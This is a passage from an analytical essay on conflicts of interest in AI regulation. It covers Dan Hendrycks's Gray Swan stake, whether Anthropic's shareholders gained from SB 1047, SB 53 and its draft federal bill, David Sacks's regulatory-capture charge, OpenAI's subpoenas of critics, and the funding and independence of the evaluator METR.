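If his account is accurate, it is good evidence that he does not care much about getting rich. Few researchers in their twenties would refuse $20 million, which was probably far more than SB 1047 could have earned him through Gray Swan. But the refusal also makes his Gray Swan stake harder to explain, because he clearly understood that owning shares in an AI company could make people doubt his judgement. He avoided that problem at xAI, then kept shares in a testing company while he campaigned for a law that required testing.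 Perhaps he saw Gray Swan as an extension of his safety research, not as part of the industry he wanted to regulate.

### What giving up the stake settled

Hendrycks had an actual conflict of interest until he gave up his shares in Gray Swan, because he was advising legislators on a bill that could affect the shares' value. Gray Swan understated this when it said he was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Knowing more about the bill makes the conflict look smaller, since Shade was not an auditing tool, but does not make it disappear, so by Davis's test it was more than apparent.

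The divestment did not prove that the charge was false. People sometimes give up an innocent interest because defending it would take too much time, but they also give up interests that should have worried them earlier. One reader of Alexander's blog wrote that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then divested. The reader was right that Hendrycks divested after the criticism began.

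Still, the most natural explanation for his decision to give up the shares is that he cared more about the bill than about the money. By July 2024 the bill had a good chance of passing the legislature, and his stake had become a convenient argument for its opponents. He could have left the campaign and kept his stake, or said nothing and waited for people to lose interest. The sacrifice was probably small, because Gray Swan was new and its prospects were uncertain, but if he had been supporting the bill to make his shares more valuable, giving them up would have defeated the purpose.

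According to the announcement, he had "decided to divest", but it is not known how he disposed of the shares. If he sold them, he may have made some money, and if he returned them to the company, his co-founders would have owned a larger percentage of it. By November 2024 he said he held no equity in any company he advised, which suggests that he had divested.

From then on he could no longer profit from Gray Swan through shares, and the role he kept was unpaid. He still had a professional connection to the company and presumably wanted his co-founders to succeed. Those ties could affect his judgement, but they are much weaker than ownership, and they were public after July 2024. Giving up the shares dealt with most of the problem for the remaining two months of the campaign, but he had owned them while the legislature was working on the earlier versions of the bill.

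### Gray Swan and Hendrycks after the veto

The veto kept the audit and testing duties from taking effect, so neither Gray Swan nor Hendrycks earned anything from them. Gray Swan still raised $40 million in its Series A in May 2026, led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Link reported that it had more than 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, cited its work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were using its platform.

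This success supports Gray Swan's claim that its business did not depend on SB 1047. The critics were also right that its customers would be the kinds of developers the bill was meant to cover. By 2026 the company was selling Shade alongside Cygnal, which monitors AI systems and blocks dangerous behaviour, and running a competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it has started offering compliance audits.

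Hendrycks gave up a stake that turned out to be worth more than he could have known. The announcement did not include a valuation, but if the new investors bought a fifth of Gray Swan for their $40 million, the company was worth $200 million and each 1 percent was worth $2 million. Link named Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter as co-founders and did not mention Hendrycks. It is unclear whether he still advises the company.

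In November 2024, soon after the veto, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company then valued at $14 billion that prepares data for training AI models, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He said Scale would pay him $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI, and give him no equity. He had already been working with Scale for about a year on research into the safety and abilities of AI models.

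These roles pay him very little and come with no shares, so they give him almost no financial reason to favour either company. They do give him access to people and information, which he might be reluctant to lose by criticising the companies too harshly. Joining xAI, at least, did not change his public position. His organisation had warned in its newsletter that a new AI company run by Musk would increase competition and leave developers less time for safety, and he told Time after he joined that the warning still stood.

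The Center for AI Safety signed the statement against Anthropic, a Gray Swan customer, just before Anthropic's listing. That would have been odd if Hendrycks had still been trying to increase Gray Swan's sales.

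## Who would have gained from AI safety laws, and who from blocking them?

The tests that SB 1047 required might have brought Gray Swan new customers, but companies like Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests. Anthropic's shareholders therefore had a financial reason to support the bill only if its benefits to the company would have outweighed the harm, as critics usually assume they would.

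### How a safety law could make Anthropic more valuable

The usual argument that large AI companies gain from safety laws starts with fixed costs, which are about the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a law makes every AI developer write a safety plan, test its models and hire an auditor, at a cost of $5 million a year. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. The law would cost Anthropic less than 0.01 percent of that. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it and might close, while other startups might never launch. Anthropic would then have fewer competitors and could charge more.

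A licensing system would go further, because investors would hesitate to fund a newcomer that the government might refuse a licence. Raji described this fear to Bordelon in 2023. Four professors who supported SB 1047 wrote to California's leaders that the bill had no licensing regime and did not make companies ask an agency's permission before training a model (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

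Limits on open-weight models could help Anthropic more than paperwork requirements would. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude on its own computers and charges for access. If a law made developers responsible for how others used their models, a company like Anthropic could monitor its users and cut off the dangerous ones. Developers of open-weight models could not do this, so they might stop releasing them. Wilcox calls open-weight AI Anthropic's "worst nightmare" for this reason.

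He also points to Amodei's campaign for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Their commercial benefit is easier to see than that of safety duties for developers, since the limits deprive Chinese competitors of computing power and cost Anthropic little. Nvidia, which makes the chips and has invested in Anthropic, loses the sales.

Safety laws could also help some AI companies gain public trust. A company that already has a safety policy spends little to comply with a law that requires one, and the law makes its competitors have one too. Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Banks and hospitals choosing an AI supplier may find the early publication reassuring.

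### What the same law could cost

The $5 million for plans and auditors is the smallest cost. A law can also make it easier to sue a developer after a disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic already warns investors that people may sue it over harm caused by its models.

Delays would probably cost Anthropic more than compliance. At its third-quarter rate, the company took in about $185 million a day. If a safety review delayed a new model by three weeks and reduced sales by a tenth during that time, Anthropic would lose nearly $390 million, more than 75 times the imagined annual compliance bill. It might also permanently lose customers to a competitor whose model came out on time.

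In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company turned both off for all customers to be sure of complying (Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). They were unavailable for nearly three weeks. This was an executive action rather than a safety law, but a law that let officials block dangerous models could have the same effect.

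The largest potential cost is slower growth. Investors pay for the profits they expect from much more powerful models, so a rule that delayed those models by a year or two could lower a company's share price even if current sales held up.

### A worked example

A shareholder's gain from a law is *s* × *V* × (*b* − *c*), where *s* is the shareholder's stake, *V* is the value of the company, *b* is the percentage by which the law raises that value, and *c* is the percentage by which it lowers it. The shareholder loses money only if *c* is larger than *b*.

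Forbes' upper estimate of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is 0.8 percent. In mid-2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Anthropic's latest valuation was about $18.4 billion, so a 1 percent change in the company's value would have changed the value of a stake that size by about $1.5 million. Investors later put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. At that valuation, a 1 percent change would change the stake's value by about $77 million.

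The percentages below are invented, and only show how the result depends on them:

| Imagined law | Benefit (*b*) | Cost (*c*) | Effect on a 0.8% stake, mid-2024 | Effect at $965 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | 0.5% | 0.1% | +$0.6 million | +$31 million |
| Yearly audits and more liability | 1.5% | 2.5% | −$1.5 million | −$77 million |
| A year's halt for every developer | 5% | 25% | −$29 million | −$1.5 billion |

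The second row is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If the audits drove a serious competitor out of business, the benefit might be 4 percent instead of 1.5, and the shareholder would gain $2.2 million in 2024 or $116 million at the later valuation. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it is uncertain whether SB 1047 would have enriched Anthropic's owners or cost them money.

The example also shows how much the financial motive has grown, since the same percentage change was worth 52 times as much in 2026 as in 2024. The 2024 figure, a gain or loss of $1.5 million, was negligible for Moskovitz. It somewhat understates the motive, because an investor who expected Anthropic to become enormous would also have cared about its future value. But the share price of November 2026 can't explain why someone supported a bill two years earlier.

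### Which companies do the laws cover?

The fixed-cost argument needs small companies to bear the cost, and the main American laws exempt them:

| Law | Threshold | Who is covered | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing costs for one model | Developers of the very largest models, open or closed | Nearly all startups and universities |
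| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 calculations, with the full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly companies like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Everyone who trains smaller models; large-model developers with less revenue have fewer duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same computing threshold and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Smaller companies and universities |

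The startup with $20 million in revenue would therefore have paid nothing under any of them. It could not have spent $100 million training one model, and SB 1047 would have given it a developer's duties for adapting somebody else's model only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training. Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, more than nine times the threshold in SB 53.

The capture argument is still partly right. A well-funded newcomer could have crossed SB 1047's $100 million threshold before it had many customers, and would have found the law harder to comply with than Google would. SB 53 handles that case better because its thresholds include revenue as well as computing power. Computing thresholds also cover more companies as training runs get larger. The argument is stronger for the 2026 audit laws in Illinois and California than for SB 53 because an audit costs more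 than publishing a plan, which matters mainly for companies that have only just become large enough to be covered.

SB 1047's effect on open-weight models was more serious. In a July 2024 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI" (quoted in Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Legislators later softened the bill, and the final version required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they still controlled. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care against disasters caused by altered versions, which is harder when anybody can alter the model. Meta, which was publishing its largest models at the time, had more to lose from this than Anthropic did.

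The companies best placed to profit from a barrier against startups mostly disliked SB 1047. Google and Meta sent Wiener their objections, and OpenAI said that regulation should come from the federal government, according to ThePrint. If the bill had mainly protected large developers from small ones, these companies would have been objecting to a law that benefited them. They may have misjudged their interests, or the bill might have helped Anthropic at their expense, but either explanation is more complicated than the claim that big companies use safety rules to crush small ones.

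Elon Musk supported SB 1047 although his company, xAI, was building models large enough to fall under it. His position resembled Moskovitz's and Tallinn's, except that he owned a far larger share of his company and ran it.

### What did Anthropic ask for?

In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made substantial changes. The company wanted a narrower bill and less "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state can punish a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurs. It preferred what it called a deterrence model, in which developers would write their own safety plans, and the quality of a plan would count for or against its developer in court if the developer's model caused a catastrophe.

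The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) praised the way safety plans would affect liability, because this would give companies a real incentive to think about risks in advance. It still objected to the remaining pre-harm enforcement, particularly in the auditing rules and the powers of the state's Government Operations Agency.

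The company's support in August was lukewarm. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill, which is roughly true of its position in July but wrong about its position in August.

The letters fit poorly with the theory that donors with Anthropic shares paid for a campaign that Anthropic wanted. Hendrycks's organisation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was promoting a stronger bill than Anthropic would accept. Anthropic objected to audits, which critics thought were the part of the bill most likely to burden competitors. If Moskovitz hoped such grants would raise the value of his shares, he was supporting people whom Anthropic's own lobbyists were trying to restrain.

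Anthropic's pressure did make SB 1047 less strict, though. Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules, and a company that persuades legislators to remove enforcement powers may be serving its own interests. Anthropic may equally have been right that a new agency would write bad rules about a technology it did not yet understand.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, saying it had considered the lessons of California's previous attempt (Anthropic (2025)). It was the only major AI company to do so, while OpenAI lobbied against the bill. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not make them hire auditors. Anthropic already published such a framework, so the law required little change from it, while preventing its competitors from keeping theirs secret. This bill best fits the trust argument, and Anthropic probably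 expected some advantage from it. But the competitors it affected were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which were larger than Anthropic and hardly needed protection from it.

### The draft federal bill

A better example of a rule that suits Anthropic is one it wrote itself. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company's representatives had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms:

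- Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, whom they could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
- An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
- The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could suspend it.
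- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The federal law would override some state laws, including California's.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

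Some of the harshest criticism came from people who want stricter regulation. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI safety blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's business interests ahead of safety. He compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives that summer, and found that Anthropic's version overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement.

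Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, for example by employing auditors continuously. But it gave the government much weaker powers to write detailed rules and to shut models down in an emergency. Bullock noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a company he disliked.

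In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and export restrictions followed in June. A safety bill that required a judge's approval for a shutdown would make another sudden one less likely, and investors would value that. This is a clear private benefit, but it comes from restraining the government rather than from frightening people or harming startups, and OpenAI and Google would share it.

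The bill's override of state laws is harder to defend. Anthropic had opposed the Trump administration's attempt to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws, and wrote in June 2026 that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". It can argue that its bill is that strong law. If thezvi is right about the enforcement provisions, California would be giving up rules that work for federal rules that might not. No evidence links Moskovitz or Tallinn to the draft.

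### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that list their shares must describe the main risks to their business and can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Anthropic's prospectus therefore deserves more trust than a blog post on the same subject.

In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic says it has supported, and expects to keep supporting, rules that could raise its compliance costs, limit how it develops or releases products, "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It also advocates industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, and warns that these would apply to Anthropic itself and could affect when it releases new models. It adds that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and could impose stricter requirements on it than on less open competitors.

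The words "relative to competitors" contradict the capture theory, which holds that regulation would hurt competitors more than Anthropic. They don't settle the question, because lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to list whatever might go wrong and have no reason to add that a rule might greatly benefit the company. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risks. The filing shows that Anthropic recognises real drawbacks to the regulation it supports, but not whether the benefits are larger.

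The political downsides have been more visible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its public positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

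### Why a slowdown is different

Large developers can afford to publish a plan or hire an auditor, but a long halt would be harder for them to bear because they have borrowed and spent money expecting to keep growing.

Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in his reading of the company's prospectus. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, which would be at least two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. He also finds that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A ban on using AI this way would harm the most valuable part of the business.

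A short pause might still favour whoever was ahead. In October 2026 thezvi considered Anthropic's newest model the best available, and the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have survived six months without a new model more easily than a struggling competitor. This may be why Amodei's call for a slower pace worries people who distrust him. According to thezvi, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Both an owner protecting his shares and a sincere chief executive who thought that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody more careless would insist on that condition.

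A long or indefinite halt to AI development would reduce the value of every leading developer. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against Karnofsky, who worked on standards that companies could accept, than against Tallinn, who signed a call for a ban on superintelligence.

### Sacks's charge and the replies

On 14 October 2025, in response to an essay by Jack Clark about his fears about AI, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fearmongering. According to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Sacks was claiming that the company wanted laws that would benefit itself and bury startups in paperwork. Zeff had heard Clark give the essay as a speech at a conference in Berkeley, and thought it was a genuine account of his worries.

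Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company wanted a single federal standard. A week later Amodei published a longer statement rejecting "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Both points are good. A startup that builds a product on Claude pays Anthropic for every use, so a law that bankrupted such companies would cost Anthropic sales. The customer argument is weaker for startups that train their own models, because they compete with Anthropic.

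Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations. Musk, who had supported SB 1047 fourteen months earlier, endorsed Sacks.

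Zeff added that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. This reply became stronger in 2026, when the government became a much more dangerous enemy. Still, it doesn't rule out attempted regulatory capture, since a company can attempt it and do it badly.

### The accusers' interests

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was among the most active opponents of SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. The firm clearly had a financial interest, having invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Blocking the bill would probably have helped those three more than the hundreds of small companies it had also backed, which the bill would have exempted.

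It was lobbying openly for itself, so it did not have a conflict of interest in the strict sense. The same is true of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of business. The complaint about the campaign is that it spread false claims about the bill, which disclosing an interest does not excuse. Zeff reports that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send startup founders to jail, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted among many misrepresentations of it.

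Sacks's case is more serious because he held a position of trust. He advised the president on AI while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, his investment firm. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. US law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had given him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The government can grant a waiver when it decides that the interest is too small to affect the official's judgement. Sacks denied any conflict and said he had sold his most sensitive holdings.

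A waiver makes the conduct lawful but doesn't remove the financial interest. Sacks had an actual conflict of interest by the definition used for Moskovitz, and his was more direct because he shaped policy himself. It is less certain how much he stood to gain from attacking state safety laws. Most of his companies were probably too small for SB 53 to cover, so the thresholds that weaken his charge against Anthropic also weaken the charge against him. His companies could have gained more from cheap open-weight models and from light regulation in general.

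His ally Sriram Krishnan, who accused safety groups of sneaking in national laws through California, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the White House. A former or outside employer's interests may affect an official's judgement without anyone giving instructions, and the same applies to the Horizon fellows.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI sought information about its critics' funding through subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. It sent them to Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and to six other nonprofits that had criticised the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several organisations had opposed the company's restructuring at about the same time as Musk was suing it, and that this "raised transparency questions about who was funding them".

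OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying for Encode's brief supporting his lawsuit, since a court might want to know. But OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill that OpenAI was lobbying against and that had little to do with Musk's case. A small nonprofit must pay lawyers to answer such a demand, whatever the documents contain. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

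The suspicion looks weak. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that did not receive a subpoena, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community is very critical of xAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas did not seem great. He had a financial interest in keeping quiet, which makes his criticism more credible.

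### Money in elections

Both sides also pay for political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards.

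Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of the $125 million that Leading the Future had raised, but the smaller sum doesn't prove purer motives. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, so a law that raised its value by only 0.01 percent would be worth $96.5 million to its shareholders, almost five times the donation. For its opponents, $125 million is also very little next to the value of OpenAI or Meta. All of these companies can easily afford to spend this much, whether or not they believe what they say.

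These donations are open attempts by companies and investors to get laws they like, so voters can discount any advertisement that clearly shows who paid for it. Moskovitz and Tallinn raise a different problem when they fund groups that legislators regard as disinterested.

Some critics combine the two kinds of money. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report summary from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. It counts $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion promised, so donors have not yet given about 86 percent of the total. It also counts $611 million in political donations, nearly all to Democrats. These are general donations made for many reasons, so they are little evidence of anyone's plans for AI law. Moskovitz, for example, would probably have opposed Trump even if Anthropic had never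 existed.

### Does it matter who makes the accusation?

Sacks's investments are a reason to check his claims, but they don't make them false. If he claims that SB 53 burdens startups, a reader can look up the revenue threshold and see that the law mostly doesn't. If he claims that Anthropic lobbies for regulation, a reader can confirm it in the prospectus.

An accuser's interests matter more when his claim rests on his own judgement. Nobody can verify whether Clark's fears are sincere, so the weight of Sacks's opinion about them depends on how fair he is, and he had a political quarrel with the company as well as investments of his own. Hoffman's praise calls for the same caution.

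People who look for conflicts of interest often have financial stakes of their own. Pirate Wires belongs to Mike Solana, who works for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm with investments in AI. The Pirate Wires article exaggerated how much SB 1047 would benefit Gray Swan, but within a week of its publication Hendrycks had agreed to give up his shares.

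## Are groups funded from Anthropic wealth independent of Anthropic?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. As a first step, he proposed that each company give outside evaluators almost the same access as its own staff. Anthropic turned to METR, a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI models can do and whether their developers can control them. Two days later Bass argued in his post that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly because its money came, through several intermediaries, from Anthropic shares. David Sacks told people to "stop pretending METR is independent".

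This charge matters more than most charges against individual donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn could at most pay people who advised lawmakers, but METR tells the public how dangerous Anthropic's models are, often using information that nobody else outside the company can see.

### Bass's chain

Bass's argument has five links:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures. They were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.
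2. Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving, pays for most of the groups that work on AI safety.
3. METR is one of these groups, so it cannot afford a finding that would hurt Anthropic.
4. The same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose reporters write about the dangers of AI for outlets such as Time, Science and the Los Angeles Times.
5. The articles alarm the public, which creates demand for regulation and for evaluators like METR. Anthropic gains from the publicity and the rules, its shares rise, and the foundation has more to spend.

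Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. Protos reported that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views and reminded several readers of Sam Bankman-Fried, but it did not check whether Bass was right.

Bass treats several kinds of dependence as one. A group depends on a company if the company pays it or controls something it needs. It depends on a donor if the donor could stop giving, and a donor who holds shares in the company has less to give when the share price falls. It depends on a community if its staff could lose friends, their spouses' goodwill or their next job by offending people in that community. METR could refuse every dollar from Anthropic and still depend on it through donors and community ties.

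### Is Anthropic stock most of Good Ventures' portfolio?

Bass's $7.7 billion figure corresponds to Forbes' upper limit of 0.8 percent for the donated stake, so he should have written "at most" instead of "more than". He also assumed that Good Ventures holds the shares, which nobody has confirmed.

Suppose that Good Ventures does hold them, that the stake really is 0.8 percent, and that it comes on top of the $10.1 billion in assets in the foundation's latest available tax filing. The stake would then make up this much of the total:

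| Date | Value of a 0.8% stake | Share of Good Ventures' assets |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $0.48 billion | 5% |
| May 2026 | $7.7 billion | 43% |
| 19 November 2026, at the offer price | $12 billion | 54% |
| 28 November 2026, with Anthropic near $1 trillion | About $8 billion | About 44% |

So even on assumptions that favour Bass, the stake was probably a little under half of the portfolio when he posted. If the $10.1 billion already included the shares at their early 2025 value, the percentages rise by only a point or two. A stake of 0.4 percent would have been 28 percent of the portfolio in May. The stake could still have been more than half, because the foundation's other investments will have changed in value since the filing and it has kept making grants. But Bass stated this as fact, and it can't be established from the filing, which doesn't name Anthropic.

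He was right that the stake had become very large relative to the foundation's other assets. A funder with two-fifths of its assets in one company could keep operating if that company collapsed, but it would have to scale back its plans.

Coefficient Giving passed $1 billion in annual giving last year and expects its giving to grow by half this year and by half again the year after, according to an interview with Berger described in the BusinessDay column *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. This growth is consistent with Bass's loop, but also with Coefficient Giving's search for new donors, who have contributed more than $300 million for global health in the last few years. Berger replied to Bass that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, but that doesn't settle how much of the growth the shares will pay for.

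### Who pays METR?

METR lives almost entirely on donations. METR publishes a list of its supporters, which includes:

- the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street
- foundations such as Pew, Packard, Sijbrandij and Schmidt Sciences
- the AI Security Institute, a British government body
- pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden
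- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives
- individuals such as Dylan Field, who runs the software company Figma.

A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's public list of supporters. They may still have given money, because the list ends with "many others" and a pooled fund can pass on money from donors METR never names. But METR would be unlikely to leave out a supporter that paid for most of its work. None of METR's budget can be traced to Moskovitz and Tuna from the list, and their true share is probably small.

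METR's first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, but donors often commit money for several years, so METR's yearly budget may be much lower. METR has not said publicly how much of the $71 million each donor promised. This is the largest gap in its case for independence, because a list of names does not show whether one donor supplies half the money.

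Bass's third link requires that METR would lose much of its income if Anthropic failed, and a few shared donors aren't enough to show that. The fortunes behind Pew, Packard and Figma have little to do with Anthropic, and Jane Street's traders and the British government would still have money if it failed.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for AI models, provides a contrast. Its *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving made five grants to it between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in the last one. Bass would have had a much stronger case if he had argued that Epoch AI depends on Moskovitz and Tuna, and an easier one to make, because Epoch AI publishes the numbers.

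METR takes money from early Anthropic investors, though not mainly from the person Bass named. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, invested in the Series A alongside Moskovitz. Tallinn, who led that round, gave METR $120,000 in 2025 and $428,000 as part of a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. The total, $548,000, is less than 1 percent of what METR raised in those six months of 2026. The money gives Tallinn little influence because METR could lose it without much trouble. But a reader of the list would see only the fund's name, not that its main donor holds a stake in Anthropic worth billions.

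Tallinn once supported and partly owned Faculty, a London firm that is also working with Anthropic on evaluations. The consulting company Accenture has since bought Faculty, and he presumably sold his shares then. If so, he no longer has a financial interest in the firm.

### What METR needs from Anthropic

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Protos reported that METR's conflict-of-interest policy also says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. These statements contradict Bass's "payroll" remark in its ordinary sense.

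METR's rule on gifts from AI companies' employees used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. This was presumably METR's policy at the time, so a company's staff could have supplied almost half the funding of the organisation that evaluated it. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept any gift made by such employees or at their direction.

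Some evaluators charge the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. An evaluator that charges its subjects still needs to keep them as customers. METR avoids this but needs to keep the support of its donors.

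METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in an amount it describes as significant. AI companies normally charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a long test of an AI agent can use a great many tokens. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they save it money it would otherwise have to raise.

Access to unreleased models matters more to METR than the tokens do. METR cannot study these models without the developer's permission, and its reputation depends largely on seeing what others have not. A company could therefore punish a harsh report by withholding access, without withdrawing any money. METR has worked with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), so no single one could close it down. Losing Anthropic's cooperation would still hurt, because no other developer gives METR so much to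 review.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or "operationally". METR meets the equity standard as an organisation and seems to meet the financial one. It is harder to see how any evaluator that works inside a company, on the company's equipment, could avoid depending on it operationally.

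NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, based on a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand that METR redact passages in certain narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what they contain. METR said its report would describe the scope and limits of its access.

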